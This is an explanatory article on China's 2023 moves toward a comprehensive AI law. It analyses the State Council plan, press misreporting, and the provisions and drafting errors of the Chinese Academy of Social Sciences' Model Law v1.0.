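# Proposals for a comprehensive Chinese AI law in 2023

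## What the State Council announced in June 2023

In 2023 two proposals appeared in China for a comprehensive artificial intelligence law, meaning a single national statute on AI in general rather than separate rules for particular uses. On 6 June the State Council, China's cabinet, which drafts many of the laws that the legislature passes, published its legislative work plan for the year and listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law in it. In August a research team published the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023), a full text of what such a statute might contain. The Model Law was never a government bill. As of December 2026 China has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

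In June 2023, the State Council committed to much less than most newspapers reported. Knowing how a bill gets to a vote helps explain why.

### How a Chinese law comes about

China's national legislature is the National People's Congress (NPC). Its nearly 3,000 deputies meet for only about ten days a year, so its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, does most of the lawmaking. The committee has around 170 members and usually meets every two months. NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide from a website that follows the legislature, divides the lawmaking process into planning, drafting, deliberation and voting.

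Each project has a lead drafting body, usually a ministry or agency under the State Council. The ministry or agency sends its draft to the State Council, and the Ministry of Justice circulates it for comment and revises it. This can take years. According to China Justice Observer's *How Are Laws Made in China?*, the State Council submits drafts it has approved to the Standing Committee, a right it shares with a few other central bodies, such as the Supreme People's Court.

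By default, the Standing Committee reviews a bill at three separate sessions before voting on it. Two reviews are enough if there is broad agreement, and one is enough in an emergency or for a narrow or partial amendment that nobody disputes. A bill needs the votes of a majority of all sitting members to pass. Bills that go through three reviews typically pass 6 to 14 months after the first, and NPC Observer puts the average for 51 such bills in the previous five-year term at about ten months. Even if the State Council had submitted an AI bill in December 2023, it would not ordinarily have become law before mid-2024.

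The confusion of June 2023 arose because there is more than one legislative plan. The State Council issues a yearly list of the bills and regulations it intends to work on. The Standing Committee issues its own yearly list, as well as a plan for its five-year term. A project can appear on one of these without appearing on the others.

### The rules that already existed

By June 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, already had rules in force on recommendation algorithms (the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees) and on deep synthesis (using machines to generate or alter images, sound and video, as in deepfakes). It had also published draft rules on generative AI in April. On 10 July, it and six other agencies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023),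 which took effect on 15 August.

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, stop illegal content when they find it, and report it to the authorities. They must also label generated images and video as the earlier deep synthesis rules require. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms under the earlier recommendation rules.

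All three are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies make on their own authority and which rank below both laws and State Council regulations. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, the agencies punish violations according to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the agencies can warn, criticise publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Under Article 23, a provider needs a licence only if a law or State Council regulation requires one. Creating a permit system or a scale of fines specifically for AI would therefore take a law or a State Council regulation.

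The people who called for a statute mostly gave broader reasons. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) quotes Li Zonghui, a scholar of AI law in Nanjing, who traced the idea to the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, which called for an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms. Li also said that AI was spreading into medicine, transport and finance, where it was infringing on individual rights and creating hidden dangers to public safety. In the legislature, thirty deputies led by Fang Lan of the Shaanxi delegation introduced a bill in 2023 asking for an AI law. They cited safety, ethics and leaks of private data, and wanted a system of supervision and review and international cooperation on standards.

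Deputies use such bills to raise a subject. According to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024), the NPC has not acted directly on a deputies' legislative bill in four decades, and only about half of these bills include a draft text.

### The two tiers of the plan

In the English summary on its website, the State Council (2023) mentioned 17 draft laws, in areas such as food security, infectious diseases and cultural relics, and 17 administrative regulations. It did not mention AI.

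*Legislative Projects in the 2023 Legislative Work Plan and the Bodies Responsible for Drafting Them* (2023), the annex to the State Council's plan, sorts draft laws into two tiers. The first is a numbered list of 17 drafts that the State Council "plans to submit" to the Standing Committee during the year, each with its drafting body in brackets. For example, the Ministry of Education is listed for the Academic Degrees Law and the central bank for the revision of the Anti-Money Laundering Law. The second tier is an unnumbered paragraph of 34 drafts that the State Council is "preparing to submit", with no drafting bodies listed. The AI law is the 25th draft in this second tier, between a Radio and Television Law and a Pharmacists Law.

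The annex omits the drafting body for every law in the preparatory tier, so the lack of a named drafter does not show that nobody was writing an AI law. Some of the other 33 drafts were well advanced. The NPC's special committees report on deputies' bills each autumn and winter, and their reports give a fairly good picture of each draft's progress. In the National People's Congress' *Report on the Results of Deliberation on Bills Put Forward by Deputies* (2023), the environment committee notes that two agencies had sent a finished draft of the National Parks Law to the State Council, and that the Ministry of Justice was collecting comments on it. The Ministry of Finance had submitted its Accounting Law draft in August 2021, and the Ministry of Education its Teachers Law draft in October 2022. All three laws were in the same tier as the AI law.

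The education, science, culture and public health committee considered the deputies' AI bill in November 2023. It recorded that State Council departments had organised research and preliminary studies, with discussions on privacy and on who is liable when AI causes harm, but it mentioned no draft. The AI law was clearly among the least advanced projects, though the revision of the Prisons Law was also still at the stage of studying the difficult questions.

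Even the 17 bills that the State Council "plans to submit" could be delayed. By the end of October 2023 the Standing Committee had held a first review of at least four of them, including the Preschool Education Law and the revised Cultural Relics Protection Law. But when the committees reported that month, the Energy Law and the revision of the Mineral Resources Law were still with the Ministry of Justice. A bill that the State Council was only "preparing to submit" was therefore a long way from a vote.

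### How the press reported it

Most of the coverage omitted this distinction. The Global Times reported on 8 June that a draft AI law "will be submitted" to the Standing Committee for review in 2023. TechNode's *China includes AI law in this year's legislative work plan* (2023) used the same verb but added that there was no specific timeline. Feng (2023) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* that China expected to have a draft ready for lawmakers within the year, "among more than 50 measures" up for review.

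The annex contains no list of 50 bills due for review. It lists 17 bills in the upper tier and 34 in the preparatory tier, for a total of 51. The error came from adding the two tiers together and treating them as the same.

Translation may explain part of this. In Chinese the two tiers differ by a single word before the verb "submit", and both are easily translated as "will submit". But the Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so translation is unlikely to be the only reason. Half a year after ChatGPT came out, a report that the cabinet was about to send an AI law to the legislature was also more newsworthy than a report that it was considering one.

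Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that China "is considering drafting" a law, that the plan included preparing a draft, and that the timeline remained unclear.

### What the legislature had on its own plans

The Standing Committee had published its own plan for 2023 a week earlier, on 29 May. Xinhua's *China's national legislature releases legislative plan for 2023* (2023) counts 18 new bills for a first reading and 17 carried over. None of them was an AI law. The NPC Standing Committee's *2023 Work Priorities* (2023), a companion document, lists some 35 laws to make or revise and does not mention AI. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) found only one truly novel project among the new bills, a Patriotic Education Law.

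The Standing Committee's plan also had a reserve list of 25 "backup projects", bills that would probably pass eventually but were unlikely to come up in 2023. Ten of these were entirely new laws, and seven of those, including the Telecommunications Law and the Farmland Protection Law, were also in the State Council's preparatory tier. The AI law was not on the reserve list either.

On 7 September, the Standing Committee released a more important document, its legislative plan for the five-year term ending in 2028 (full translation in NPC Observer 2023). The plan does not list an AI law in any of its three categories. Category I has 79 numbered projects for which conditions are fairly ripe and which the Standing Committee expects to review during the term. Category II has another 51, which should be put forward once conditions are ripe. The third category names areas that need more study.

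The AI law is the only one of the 34 drafts in the preparatory tier of the State Council's June list that does not appear in Category I or II of this plan. A few of the other 33 appear under what looks like a new title or are paired with a related law.

AI appears in a paragraph at the end of Category I. The paragraph covers legislative work outside the numbered list that would carry out decisions of the Communist Party's central leadership in several broad fields, including efforts to "advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence". If these efforts require writing, changing, repealing or interpreting a law, or passing a decision, the Standing Committee will schedule that work "at the appropriate time".

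The paragraph does not commit anyone to an AI law. It names no bill, drafting body or date, and all of it depends on someone first finding legislation necessary. The Standing Committee could also act on it with a much smaller measure than a comprehensive statute, such as adding an article on AI to an existing law, as it later did with the Cybersecurity Law.

Still, the paragraph gave AI legislation a higher priority than the previous five-year plan, which had listed AI among the Category III areas for further study. NPC Observer reads the wording to mean that AI legislation would get the same priority as any other Category I project, though without any certainty that the legislature would take up an AI law. A similar paragraph in the previous plan covered defence and national security, and the legislature of that term passed a fair number of bills in both fields. However, the leadership wanted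 laws in those fields, and in September 2023 it was not yet clear that it wanted one on AI.

The plans do not bind the legislature. Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, described the five-year plan as "aspirational and guiding in nature" and open to adjustment, and said that unlisted projects could enter a yearly plan if they were needed in practice and conditions were ripe. Still, the legislature follows its plans fairly closely. By NPC Observer's count, the two previous congresses completed about 75% of their Category I projects and 25% of those in Category II. They also completed a handful of bills from Category III or from outside the plan, and an AI law would have had to be one of these.

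## The negative list and permits in the scholars' Model Law

Zhou Hui, deputy director of the Cyber and Information Law Research Office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led the team of scholars that wrote the Model Law. The team was already studying how China regulates AI and reviews its ethics. It published the text on 15 August, ten weeks after the State Council's plan and on the day the Interim Measures took effect.

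The Model Law is not a government text, although the academy is a prominent state think tank. According to *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, observers did not generally count the academy among the key influences on China's AI policy. The drafters called their text an "expert suggestion draft". In an accompanying explanation, they offered it as a reference for legislative work and said they expected to revise it in a version 2.0, according to Webster and Zhou (2023) in *Forum*. *Forum* is a set of comments on the Model Law collected by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

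*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which Concordia AI translated for DigiChina, has 73 articles in seven chapters. The first two chapters cover general principles and state support for the industry, such as public computing power and data. Chapter 3 contains the permit system. The next three cover companies' duties, the regulator's work, and penalties, and the last contains definitions and starting dates.

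### An earlier scholars' draft

The academy had drafted a law before, on privacy. In DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), Zhou Hanhua, a vice president of the academy's law institute, recalls that a State Council office commissioned a team from the academy in 2003 to study the protection of personal information. The team finished a draft law in 2005 and published its research in three volumes a year later. The project then stalled, partly because a government reorganisation in 2008 moved it from that office to a bureau inside a ministry, where it had less impetus. Zhou also thinks privacy was a less pressing problem before cloud computing and big data became part of daily life.

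China passed its Personal Information Protection Law only in 2021. By then, technology and law had changed so much that, according to Webster and Zhou, little of the 2005 draft is visible in the final law.

FA Magazine's *China’s AI Law Will Focus On Industry Applications*, a commentary from September 2023, is rosier about scholars' influence. It credits earlier scholarly work with most of the fundamental principles of the 2021 law, and predicts that many core elements of the Model Law would likewise end up in the AI law. (It also expected a government bill to reach the legislature before the end of 2023. None did.)

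Both accounts of the privacy law could be right. Privacy laws around the world share many principles, and Zhou Hanhua pointed out that parts of the Chinese bill resembled the EU's data protection regulation. Shared principles are therefore weak evidence that legislators used the early draft. Zhou worked on both that draft and the Model Law. The Model Law arguably started from a weaker position, because it came out of the academy's own research programme, whereas a State Council office had asked for the privacy draft.

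### Why the drafters wanted a list

The Model Law's negative list is a published list of AI products and services that are allowed only with a government permit. Products and services not on the list need only a filing, which means registering information about them with the authorities.

According to Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, the drafters' explanation presents the list as a way to balance safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line. Zhou Hui gave a more specific reason in 2024, by which time the team had reached version 2.0. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *The AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility* (2024), a collection of short essays by Chinese specialists, Zhou Hui argued that AI changes quickly and that the law should avoid unclear standards for sorting it by risk, because these would leave companies unsure what to expect and raise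 their compliance costs. With a list, a company could look up its product and know which of two procedures to follow.

The negative list still sorts AI by risk, but into only two levels, and Jason Zhou saw some resemblance to the EU's AI Act. The more precisely the regulator words each entry, the more certainty companies would gain. A company can easily tell whether it makes "AI that controls an electricity grid", but would have more trouble with "AI that significantly affects public order".

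### What would go on the list

Under Article 23, the national AI regulator leads the drafting of the negative list and updates it periodically. Article 12 names this regulator as the National AI Office, a new body that the Model Law would create. The office considers how important the AI is to economic and social development. It also considers how much harm would follow for national security, the public interest, the legal rights of people and organisations, or economic order if someone attacked, tampered with or destroyed the AI, or illegally acquired or used it.

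The Model Law sets no threshold for either criterion and does not explain how to weigh one against the other. It also does not require the office to consult companies or the public.

Article 73 requires the office to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. This would give companies time to prepare, but the office gets its powers from the same law, so the State Council would presumably have to set it up early. Later revisions are a bigger problem. The office must publish them promptly, but the Model Law has no grace period for a product that is already on sale when the office adds it to the list.

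### The permit, step by step

Article 24 requires a permit to research, develop or provide a listed product, and forbids going beyond what the permit covers. The Model Law defines research and development to include designing algorithms, labelling data and training models, so a company would need a permit before it had built anything. The Interim Measures, by contrast, exclude development that does not lead to a service to the public in mainland China.

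To get a permit, an applicant must meet the conditions in Article 25:

- It must be a legal person lawfully established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen as the main person in charge.
- It must have specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and legal compliance.
- It must have working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review.
- It must have technical measures that keep the AI safe and controllable, and an emergency plan suited to the risks.
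- It must have suitable premises, facilities and funding.

A foreign company could apparently apply through a subsidiary incorporated in China and run by a Chinese citizen. An individual programmer or an informal open-source group could not apply. FA Magazine suggests the citizenship condition is meant to make enforcement easier, since the authorities could arrest the person responsible without a diplomatic incident. That is plausible, but the Model Law article itself gives no reason for the condition.

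Under Article 26, an applicant must submit proof that it meets the conditions, a catalogue of technical documents, summaries of its logs on technical safeguards, and a security assessment report on the AI. These requirements suit a finished product, but a company also needs a permit before it starts development, when there is no system to assess and there may be no logs. The Model Law uses one set of requirements for both stages and does not explain what an applicant with only a plan should submit.

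Article 27 sets the deadlines. The office has 10 working days for a preliminary review, in which it can ask for missing or corrected material. If the applicant does not respond, without good reason, the application counts as withdrawn. If the file is complete, the office must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, and the person in charge of the office can approve a 10-day extension. In the Chinese text, both periods start when the office accepts the application, so the preliminary review appears to fall within the 45 days. The office must give written reasons for a refusal.

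These deadlines are short for judging an advanced AI system. The Model Law does not make approval automatic if the office misses them, and it does not specify whether they pause while an applicant corrects its file. Under Article 52, AI work that may affect national security must also pass a separate security review, whose decision is final. The Model Law does not specify how that review fits into the 45 days.

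### Keeping the permit

Each permit specifies its duration and scope, but Article 29 leaves the duration to the office. The holder can apply for renewal six months before the permit expires. A holder that stops the work has three months to apply for cancellation. Article 30 requires the holder to display the permit number prominently on the product.

Under Article 29, the holder needs a new permit if it goes beyond the original scope, or if a technical improvement, a new use or a different group of users changes the risk. Read literally, the article covers reductions in risk as well as increases, so a company that made its system safer would have to apply again. Developers often update AI models every few weeks, so how often they had to reapply would depend largely on how big a change in risk the office considered significant.

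Under Article 28, the office may suspend a permit if the holder breaks the law and has a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated administrative penalties. The office sets a deadline for fixing the problems, and may revoke the permit if the holder misses it or has another incident or penalty after the suspension. Article 31 lets members of the public report illegal activity, and Article 32 lets them ask the office to explain work on listed AI that they have doubts about.

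In a hypothetical case, the list includes AI that controls electricity grids, and a company in Wuhan wants to build such a system. It cannot begin training a model yet. It hires safety and compliance staff, appoints a Chinese citizen as its head and submits its file, which the office accepts on 1 March. During the preliminary review, the office finds that the emergency plan is missing, and the company supplies it. If the 45-day period is not paused and counts calendar days, the office must decide by 15 April, or by 25 April with an extension.

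Two years after getting its permit, the company wants to sell the system to a city's waterworks. The permit covers only electricity, so the company has to apply again. It has also improved the system's demand forecasts, which requires a new permit only if the improvement changes the risk.

### The filing route

A product not on the list can go straight to market. Article 44 gives the provider 10 working days after launch to file its name and contact details, the product's name, form and field of use, the types of algorithm in it, and a safety self-assessment. The provider must also submit the information it proposes to make public. Under Article 45, the authority has 30 working days to register a complete filing, issue a number and announce it. If something is missing, the authority must tell the provider within 10 working days.

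A small company that launches an app to suggest recipes from a photograph of the user's fridge, for example, would have two weeks to file, leaving aside public holidays, and the authority would then have six weeks to register it. The app could legally run for eight weeks before it had a registration number. If the company later changed the type of algorithm, it would have 10 working days to update the filing. No one in government would approve the app at any point, and the only safety assessment in the file would be the company's own.

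Filing is much lighter than a permit, but it would apply to a very large number of products. The Model Law defines AI broadly, as automated systems with some autonomy that influence their surroundings through predictions, recommendations or decisions, and version 1.0 has no exemption for small providers. The existing algorithm registry covers far fewer kinds of service, yet it had about 2,600 entries by August 2024 (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*). The drafters seem to have noticed the problem, because version 2.0 requires filing only above a certain number of users.

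### The blank list

The Model Law does not name any products that would need a permit. Jason Zhou wrote in the forum that striking the right balance between innovation and safety would depend on the list's exact contents, and that writing the list would be challenging for regulators. He also noted that the drafters leave open how the list would relate to the ethics reviews that the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees.

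Mingli Shi, a privacy lawyer who contributed to the same forum, worried more about the effect on companies. A long, broad or vague list could hold back the technology that the drafters wanted to protect, and Shi found no details or criteria in the draft that would prevent this.

Shi's complaint is slightly too strong, since Article 23 does contain criteria, but they are so general that they could justify a list of five products or five hundred. For example, a bank's fraud detection, a hospital's diagnostic software and a popular chatbot are all important to the economy or society, and all could do harm if misused.

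One defence of leaving the list out of the statute is that it would go out of date quickly, and changing it would mean going back to the legislature. FA Magazine expected later regulations to fill in the list, as is usual with Chinese legislation. The EU instead named its high-risk uses in an annex to the AI Act itself. Under the Model Law, the legislature would approve a permit system without knowing what it covered, and the regulator would make the most important decision afterwards. This is also hard to reconcile with Zhou Hui's own argument for a list, because companies cannot plan around one that has not been written.

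The requirement for prior approval drew a more basic disagreement. In March 2024, another group of scholars released a rival draft that lets companies develop even the most sensitive AI without prior approval, but with extra duties. Wang and colleagues describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary by comparison. The description is not hostile, since several of them are also listed as drafters of the 2025 version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues), which still uses a negative list.

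### Harm without an attacker

Article 23's harm criterion covers only the harm that results when someone attacks, tampers with, destroys, or illegally acquires or uses an AI system. The article does not mention systems that fail by themselves, though a driving system that misreads a junction, or an autonomous agent that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, can also do serious damage.

The wording probably comes from data law. China's Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data in nearly the same terms, by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm that would follow if someone tampered with, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used it. Those criteria make sense for data because data does not act on its own.

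Article 4 of the Model Law states as a general principle that humans must always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 25 makes staff trained in human supervision a condition of a permit, and Article 50 requires providers of AI on the negative list to ensure that a person can step in or take over at any time. Concordia AI reads these two articles as signs of worry about losing control of AI, and notes that the drafters' explanation mentions "emergent" properties of models. But both articles apply only to AI already on the list, and Article 23 does not give loss of control as a reason to require a permit.

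In practice the gap may be fairly small. Most systems that would be dangerous if they malfunctioned would also be dangerous if someone tampered with them, so the office could list them anyway. It could also rely on the criterion of economic and social importance. The gap matters more for a system that is well protected against intruders but unreliable, because under Article 23 the office has no reason to treat it as riskier than a reliable one. A brief mention of malfunction in the article would have fixed this.

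### One regulator or one more

The drafters wanted a single AI regulator to avoid what Chinese officials and scholars call "nine dragons governing the water", in which several agencies claim authority over the same subject. The National AI Office would write rules, organise standards, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations. The same office would also be responsible for promoting AI development.

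Shi doubted that creating an office would be enough, citing privacy as an example. The 2021 privacy law authorises the Cyberspace Administration to coordinate, but the market regulator, the industry ministry and the police ministry still supervise parts of the field. Shi argued that the AI law would have to give the National AI Office concrete powers of investigation, regulation and enforcement, and limit the powers of existing agencies, for the office to do better.

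The Model Law goes a good way towards meeting the first of these demands. Article 51 gives the office power to make rules and deal with violations, and other articles let it issue permits and impose fines. The law does almost nothing to meet the second. Article 12 requires other departments to cooperate closely "based on their respective responsibilities", which leaves those responsibilities unchanged. The law also does not specify the office's rank, and a low-ranking office would struggle to overrule a ministry.

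Qiheng Chen, another contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, thought the boundaries would be hard to draw in principle. Agencies already regulate competition, data privacy and the industries that use AI. Before deciding what to assign to a new regulator, lawmakers would have to identify which harms from AI are new and not covered by existing law. The Model Law avoids that question by covering AI in general. If the negative list included diagnostic software, for example, a literal reading of Article 24 would require a company to get a permit from the National AI Office even if its product was already approved as a medical device.

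Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, made a more cautious recommendation in the 2024 essays: that an AI law leave room for later reform of the coordinating bodies. Existing agencies would accept this more easily, but it would delay solving the problem the drafters were trying to solve. Under version 1.0, a company whose public chatbot was not on the list would still have to register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration where existing rules required it, and then make another filing under the new law.

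## What developers and providers would have had to do

Besides obtaining a permit or making a filing, companies would have had to follow the Model Law's rules on building, testing and running AI, set out in Articles 33 to 50. Later articles set out the penalties. The text remained a scholars' proposal and was never binding.

### Two roles instead of one

Article 71 defines a developer as a person or organisation that only researches and builds AI, from designing algorithms to testing models. A provider offers AI commercially or to the public, even for free, or gives technical support for either. Users, who simply use AI for its intended purposes, have hardly any specific duties.

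The Interim Measures on generative AI do not make this distinction. The Library of Congress (2023) explains that they define a service provider as anyone who uses the technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. A lab that sells access to its model this way and a start-up that builds a homework app on it are therefore both service providers. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* notes that providers must also improve the quality of training data and write clear rules for labelling it, so on paper the start-up could be responsible for data it has never seen.

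In DigiChina's forum, Qiheng Chen called the Model Law's split between developers and providers major progress. Chen pointed out that most duties fall on providers, the companies that market AI, but that developers must help them with matters such as explanations and risk assessment. Chen thought this would stop developers from using contract terms or business secrets to avoid responsibility. That may be a little optimistic, since Article 38 makes developers share their risk records only as far as trade secrets allow.

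The definition of a developer is also flawed, because in the Chinese text a developer does *only* research and development. (DigiChina's translation puts the "only" elsewhere in the sentence, which hides the problem.) A company that trains a model and also sells it is a provider, so on a literal reading it has none of the duties addressed to developers. Even a lab that licenses its model to a single start-up is arguably offering AI commercially. The drafters can't have meant this, because few companies would be left in the category, and a regulator would presumably have treated a company that does both kinds of work as both a developer and a provider.

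### Duties for every product

Many of the duties apply whether or not a product is on the negative list. Under Article 33, developers and providers must run security tests before release, keep the AI stable and working as intended throughout its life, and keep records good enough to trace the cause of an accident. They must also patch vulnerabilities and disclose them properly. The article sets no standard for the tests and does not require anyone outside the company to check them.

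Article 35 requires providers to tell people, before they start using a product, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the setting. Providers must also explain the basics of how the product works, what it is for, what permit or filing it has, and how users can seek redress. Children, elderly people and disabled people must be able to understand the explanation.

If a product greatly affects people's rights and interests, Article 36 gives its users a right to an explanation of how it reaches its decisions. The provider can take into account the risks, the setting and the state of the technology when answering. This is realistic, since nobody can fully explain why a large neural network produced a particular output. A bigger problem is that the right belongs to users. If a bank uses AI software to turn down a loan, the bank is the user, even though the applicant has the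 most reason to ask for an explanation.

Article 37 would have required developers to guard against harmful bias in training data, design and testing, and providers to guard against it in the product's inputs and outputs. Both would also have had to carry out safety assessments and ethics reviews under existing national rules. A foreign company whose AI affected China would have had to set up an office or appoint a representative there.

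Article 38 requires providers to manage risks over the product's whole life and to keep the records for at least three years. Developers need a similar system for design, data, training and testing. The paragraph on developers ends by repeating the three-year record-keeping requirement for providers. The drafters probably meant developers, but as written the Model Law sets no retention period for developers' records.

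### When something goes wrong

The split between the two roles matters most in Article 34. Suppose the start-up's homework app begins to reveal pupils' names and addresses. The start-up must act immediately, tell its users promptly and report to the authorities how the leak happened, how far it spread, and what the start-up and its users can do about it. It need not tell users if it can effectively prevent real harm to them, but the regulator can still require it to tell them.

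The start-up must also notify the lab that built the model, and the lab must investigate at once. If the fault arose during development, the lab must immediately warn the other providers that use the model, which must then control the risk in their own products. If a regulator dealt only with the start-up, the other providers' apps would keep leaking. If the lab discovers the incident first, it must contain the problem and tell the providers.

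The Model Law goes too far in requiring a product or service to come off the market until any "problems or risks" from the development stage are solved, however small. Every large language model has known weaknesses, such as prompts that get around its safeguards. Taken literally, the article would keep most of these models offline permanently. A sensible regulator would apply it only to serious problems, but the text should have included that limit.

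### Audits and human control

Providers must also keep automatic logs, train their staff and protect their systems against attack. A provider closing a service must announce its plans 30 working days ahead and delete users' personal information within 30 working days of closing.

Under Article 46, providers must audit their data, models and outputs at least once every two years, and they can do this themselves. Article 54 lets the authorities demand an audit by a professional institution, but only after they find a significant risk or an incident.

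Zhou Hui wrote in *Platform Governance of the Safety Risks of AI Foundation Models* (2024) that outside auditors may struggle to understand how a model works in a particular setting, and that the audit can then become a formality that raises costs without finding real faults. Zhou proposed giving auditors specific standards on matters such as privacy and fairness, and publishing the audit results, but Version 1.0 requires neither.

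Developers and providers of AI on the negative list have heavier duties. Article 42 requires developers to keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and assess safety during development. Article 50 requires much the same of providers throughout the product's life. The documentation and quality systems must meet the Model Law's requirements, but the Model Law never states them.

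Article 50 requires only providers to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time, although whether they can depends largely on how the developer built the system. The article also doesn't deal with systems that act faster than people can follow. For example, an operator of software that balances an electricity grid might have a working stop button and still press it too late.

### Foundation models

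Article 43 puts special duties on developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. These duties apply even if the model is not on the negative list.

In its own work, the developer would have needed a system for preventing, monitoring and handling risks to national security, the public interest, the rights of people and organisations, and economic order. It would also have needed systems for managing the model and its data. National rules would have supplied the details, and Chen took this as leaving room for a separate regulation on foundation models.

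The developer also has duties to the companies that build on the model. It must write rules of use that spell out their obligations, help them comply, and stop serving any that seriously break the law. (DigiChina translates this as the obligations of the foundation model's own developers and providers, but the Chinese refers to those who use the model.) The developer must also treat these companies openly and fairly and not abuse a dominant market position.

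Finally, the developer must set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise how it develops the model. The text also requires the developer itself to publish a social responsibility report every year, although Jason Zhou described the report as the work of the independent body.

Much of this comes from the regulation of internet platforms. Article 58 of China's 2021 privacy law requires the largest platforms to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, write rules for the businesses that operate on them, stop serving serious violators and publish social responsibility reports. The drafters applied the same approach to AI, with foundation models in place of shopping sites and app stores.

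Zhou Hui's 2024 article sets out the case for having model developers police the applications built on their models. Applications inherit a model's flaws, so fixing a flaw in the model protects all of them. The developer also understands the model better than a regulator does and can react faster. But private companies have no legal mandate to police others, so their rules may carry little authority. Article 43 would have given developers such a mandate.

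It would not have changed the companies' incentives. Zhou expected them to work hard against illegal content and privacy leaks, which threaten their business, and to neglect subtler problems such as slight biases. Article 43 also lets the developer decide which customers have seriously broken the law, and gives those customers no way to appeal. A developer that sells its own apps might have a motive to find violations by customers that compete with it.

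The external body also looks weak, because the provision doesn't specify who appoints its members, what documents they can see, or whether they can delay a release. According to Zhou's paper, outside experts and oversight boards often lack the power and resources to change a company's decisions, and that criticism fairly applies to Zhou's own draft.

### What Article 43 leaves out

The Model Law never defines a foundation model. Its drafters could have borrowed the European Parliament's definition of June 2023, which was based on broad training data, generality of output and adaptability to many tasks. The Model Law also sets no threshold for training computation, whereas the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. As a result, a university group that trains a modest language model for several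 uses might face the same requirement as Alibaba to recruit an external supervisory body.

Article 43 also doesn't name any dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or evading human control, and a developer could comply with it without testing whether its model was dangerous. Jason Zhou took the provisions on foundation models and human control as further evidence that Chinese and international experts were converging in their concern about the most advanced AI. That seems right for the provisions on human control, but Article 43 is closer to platform regulation.

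### Fines

Under Article 61, the regulator can warn a company that breaks the rules, order it to correct the problem, confiscate its illegal gains and suspend the service. If the company refuses to correct the problem, the regulator can fine it up to RMB 1 million and fine the responsible managers and staff RMB 10,000 to 100,000 each.

In serious cases, the company faces a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the individuals face fines of RMB 100,000 to 1 million. The regulator can also halt the business or have its licence revoked. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the April draft of the Interim Measures also included fines, but the final version dropped them.

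The two ceilings, RMB 50 million and 4% of revenue, are equal for a company with revenue of RMB 1.25 billion. If the homework app's lab had revenue of RMB 5 billion, 4% would be RMB 200 million, four times the fixed ceiling. For a start-up with revenue of RMB 100 million, 4% would be only RMB 4 million, while the fixed ceiling would be half a year's revenue. The Model Law doesn't specify whether the higher or lower ceiling applies, so the regulator would apparently choose. Under Article 62, it would have to keep fines proportionate and consider factors such as intent, harm, past violations and whether the company reported the problem.

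Article 63 has a separate penalty for working on listed AI without a permit: an order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. It sets no fixed amount as an alternative, so the maximum fine would be zero for a new company with no revenue, even if it trained the most sensitive kind of AI without permission.

### Wrong article numbers

Article 63 refers to violations of Article 32, which only lets people ask the regulator to clarify their doubts about listed AI. The permit requirement is in Article 24, so Article 63 as written doesn't punish violations of it.

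Article 61 has a similar mistake. It covers violations of Articles 34 to 51, so it leaves out the duty in Article 33 to test AI before release and includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's responsibilities. A company could be fined for filing its paperwork late but not for releasing a product without testing it. The drafters almost certainly meant Articles 33 to 50, which make up the chapter on companies' duties. A paragraph of Article 64 that is missing from DigiChina's translation cites Article 42 for the cancellation of filings, but the rule is in Article 49.

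The drafters probably renumbered the articles without updating the references. Government lawyers would have caught this quickly, so it has little bearing on the merits of the proposal, but it shows that version 1.0 was far from a text that a legislature could pass.

### Compensation

People harmed by AI could also sue. Under Article 66, a developer or provider that failed in its duties under the law would be liable if its AI infringed someone's rights and caused damage, unless it could prove that it was not at fault. The court would base compensation on the victim's losses or the company's gains, or on the circumstances if it could not easily establish either.

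Presuming fault helps claimants, who can't see what happened inside a company. But the parents of the pupils in the homework case would apparently still have to show that the lab or the start-up had breached a duty. Most of the evidence would be in the companies' records, and the Model Law gives claimants no right to inspect them. It also doesn't explain how a developer and a provider should share the bill. (Version 3.0, from Zhou and colleagues, added a safe harbour that limits liability for generative AI.)

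If AI violated many people's rights, Article 67 would let public prosecutors, consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the regulator bring a case. Such a case would probably help the parents more than suing alone.

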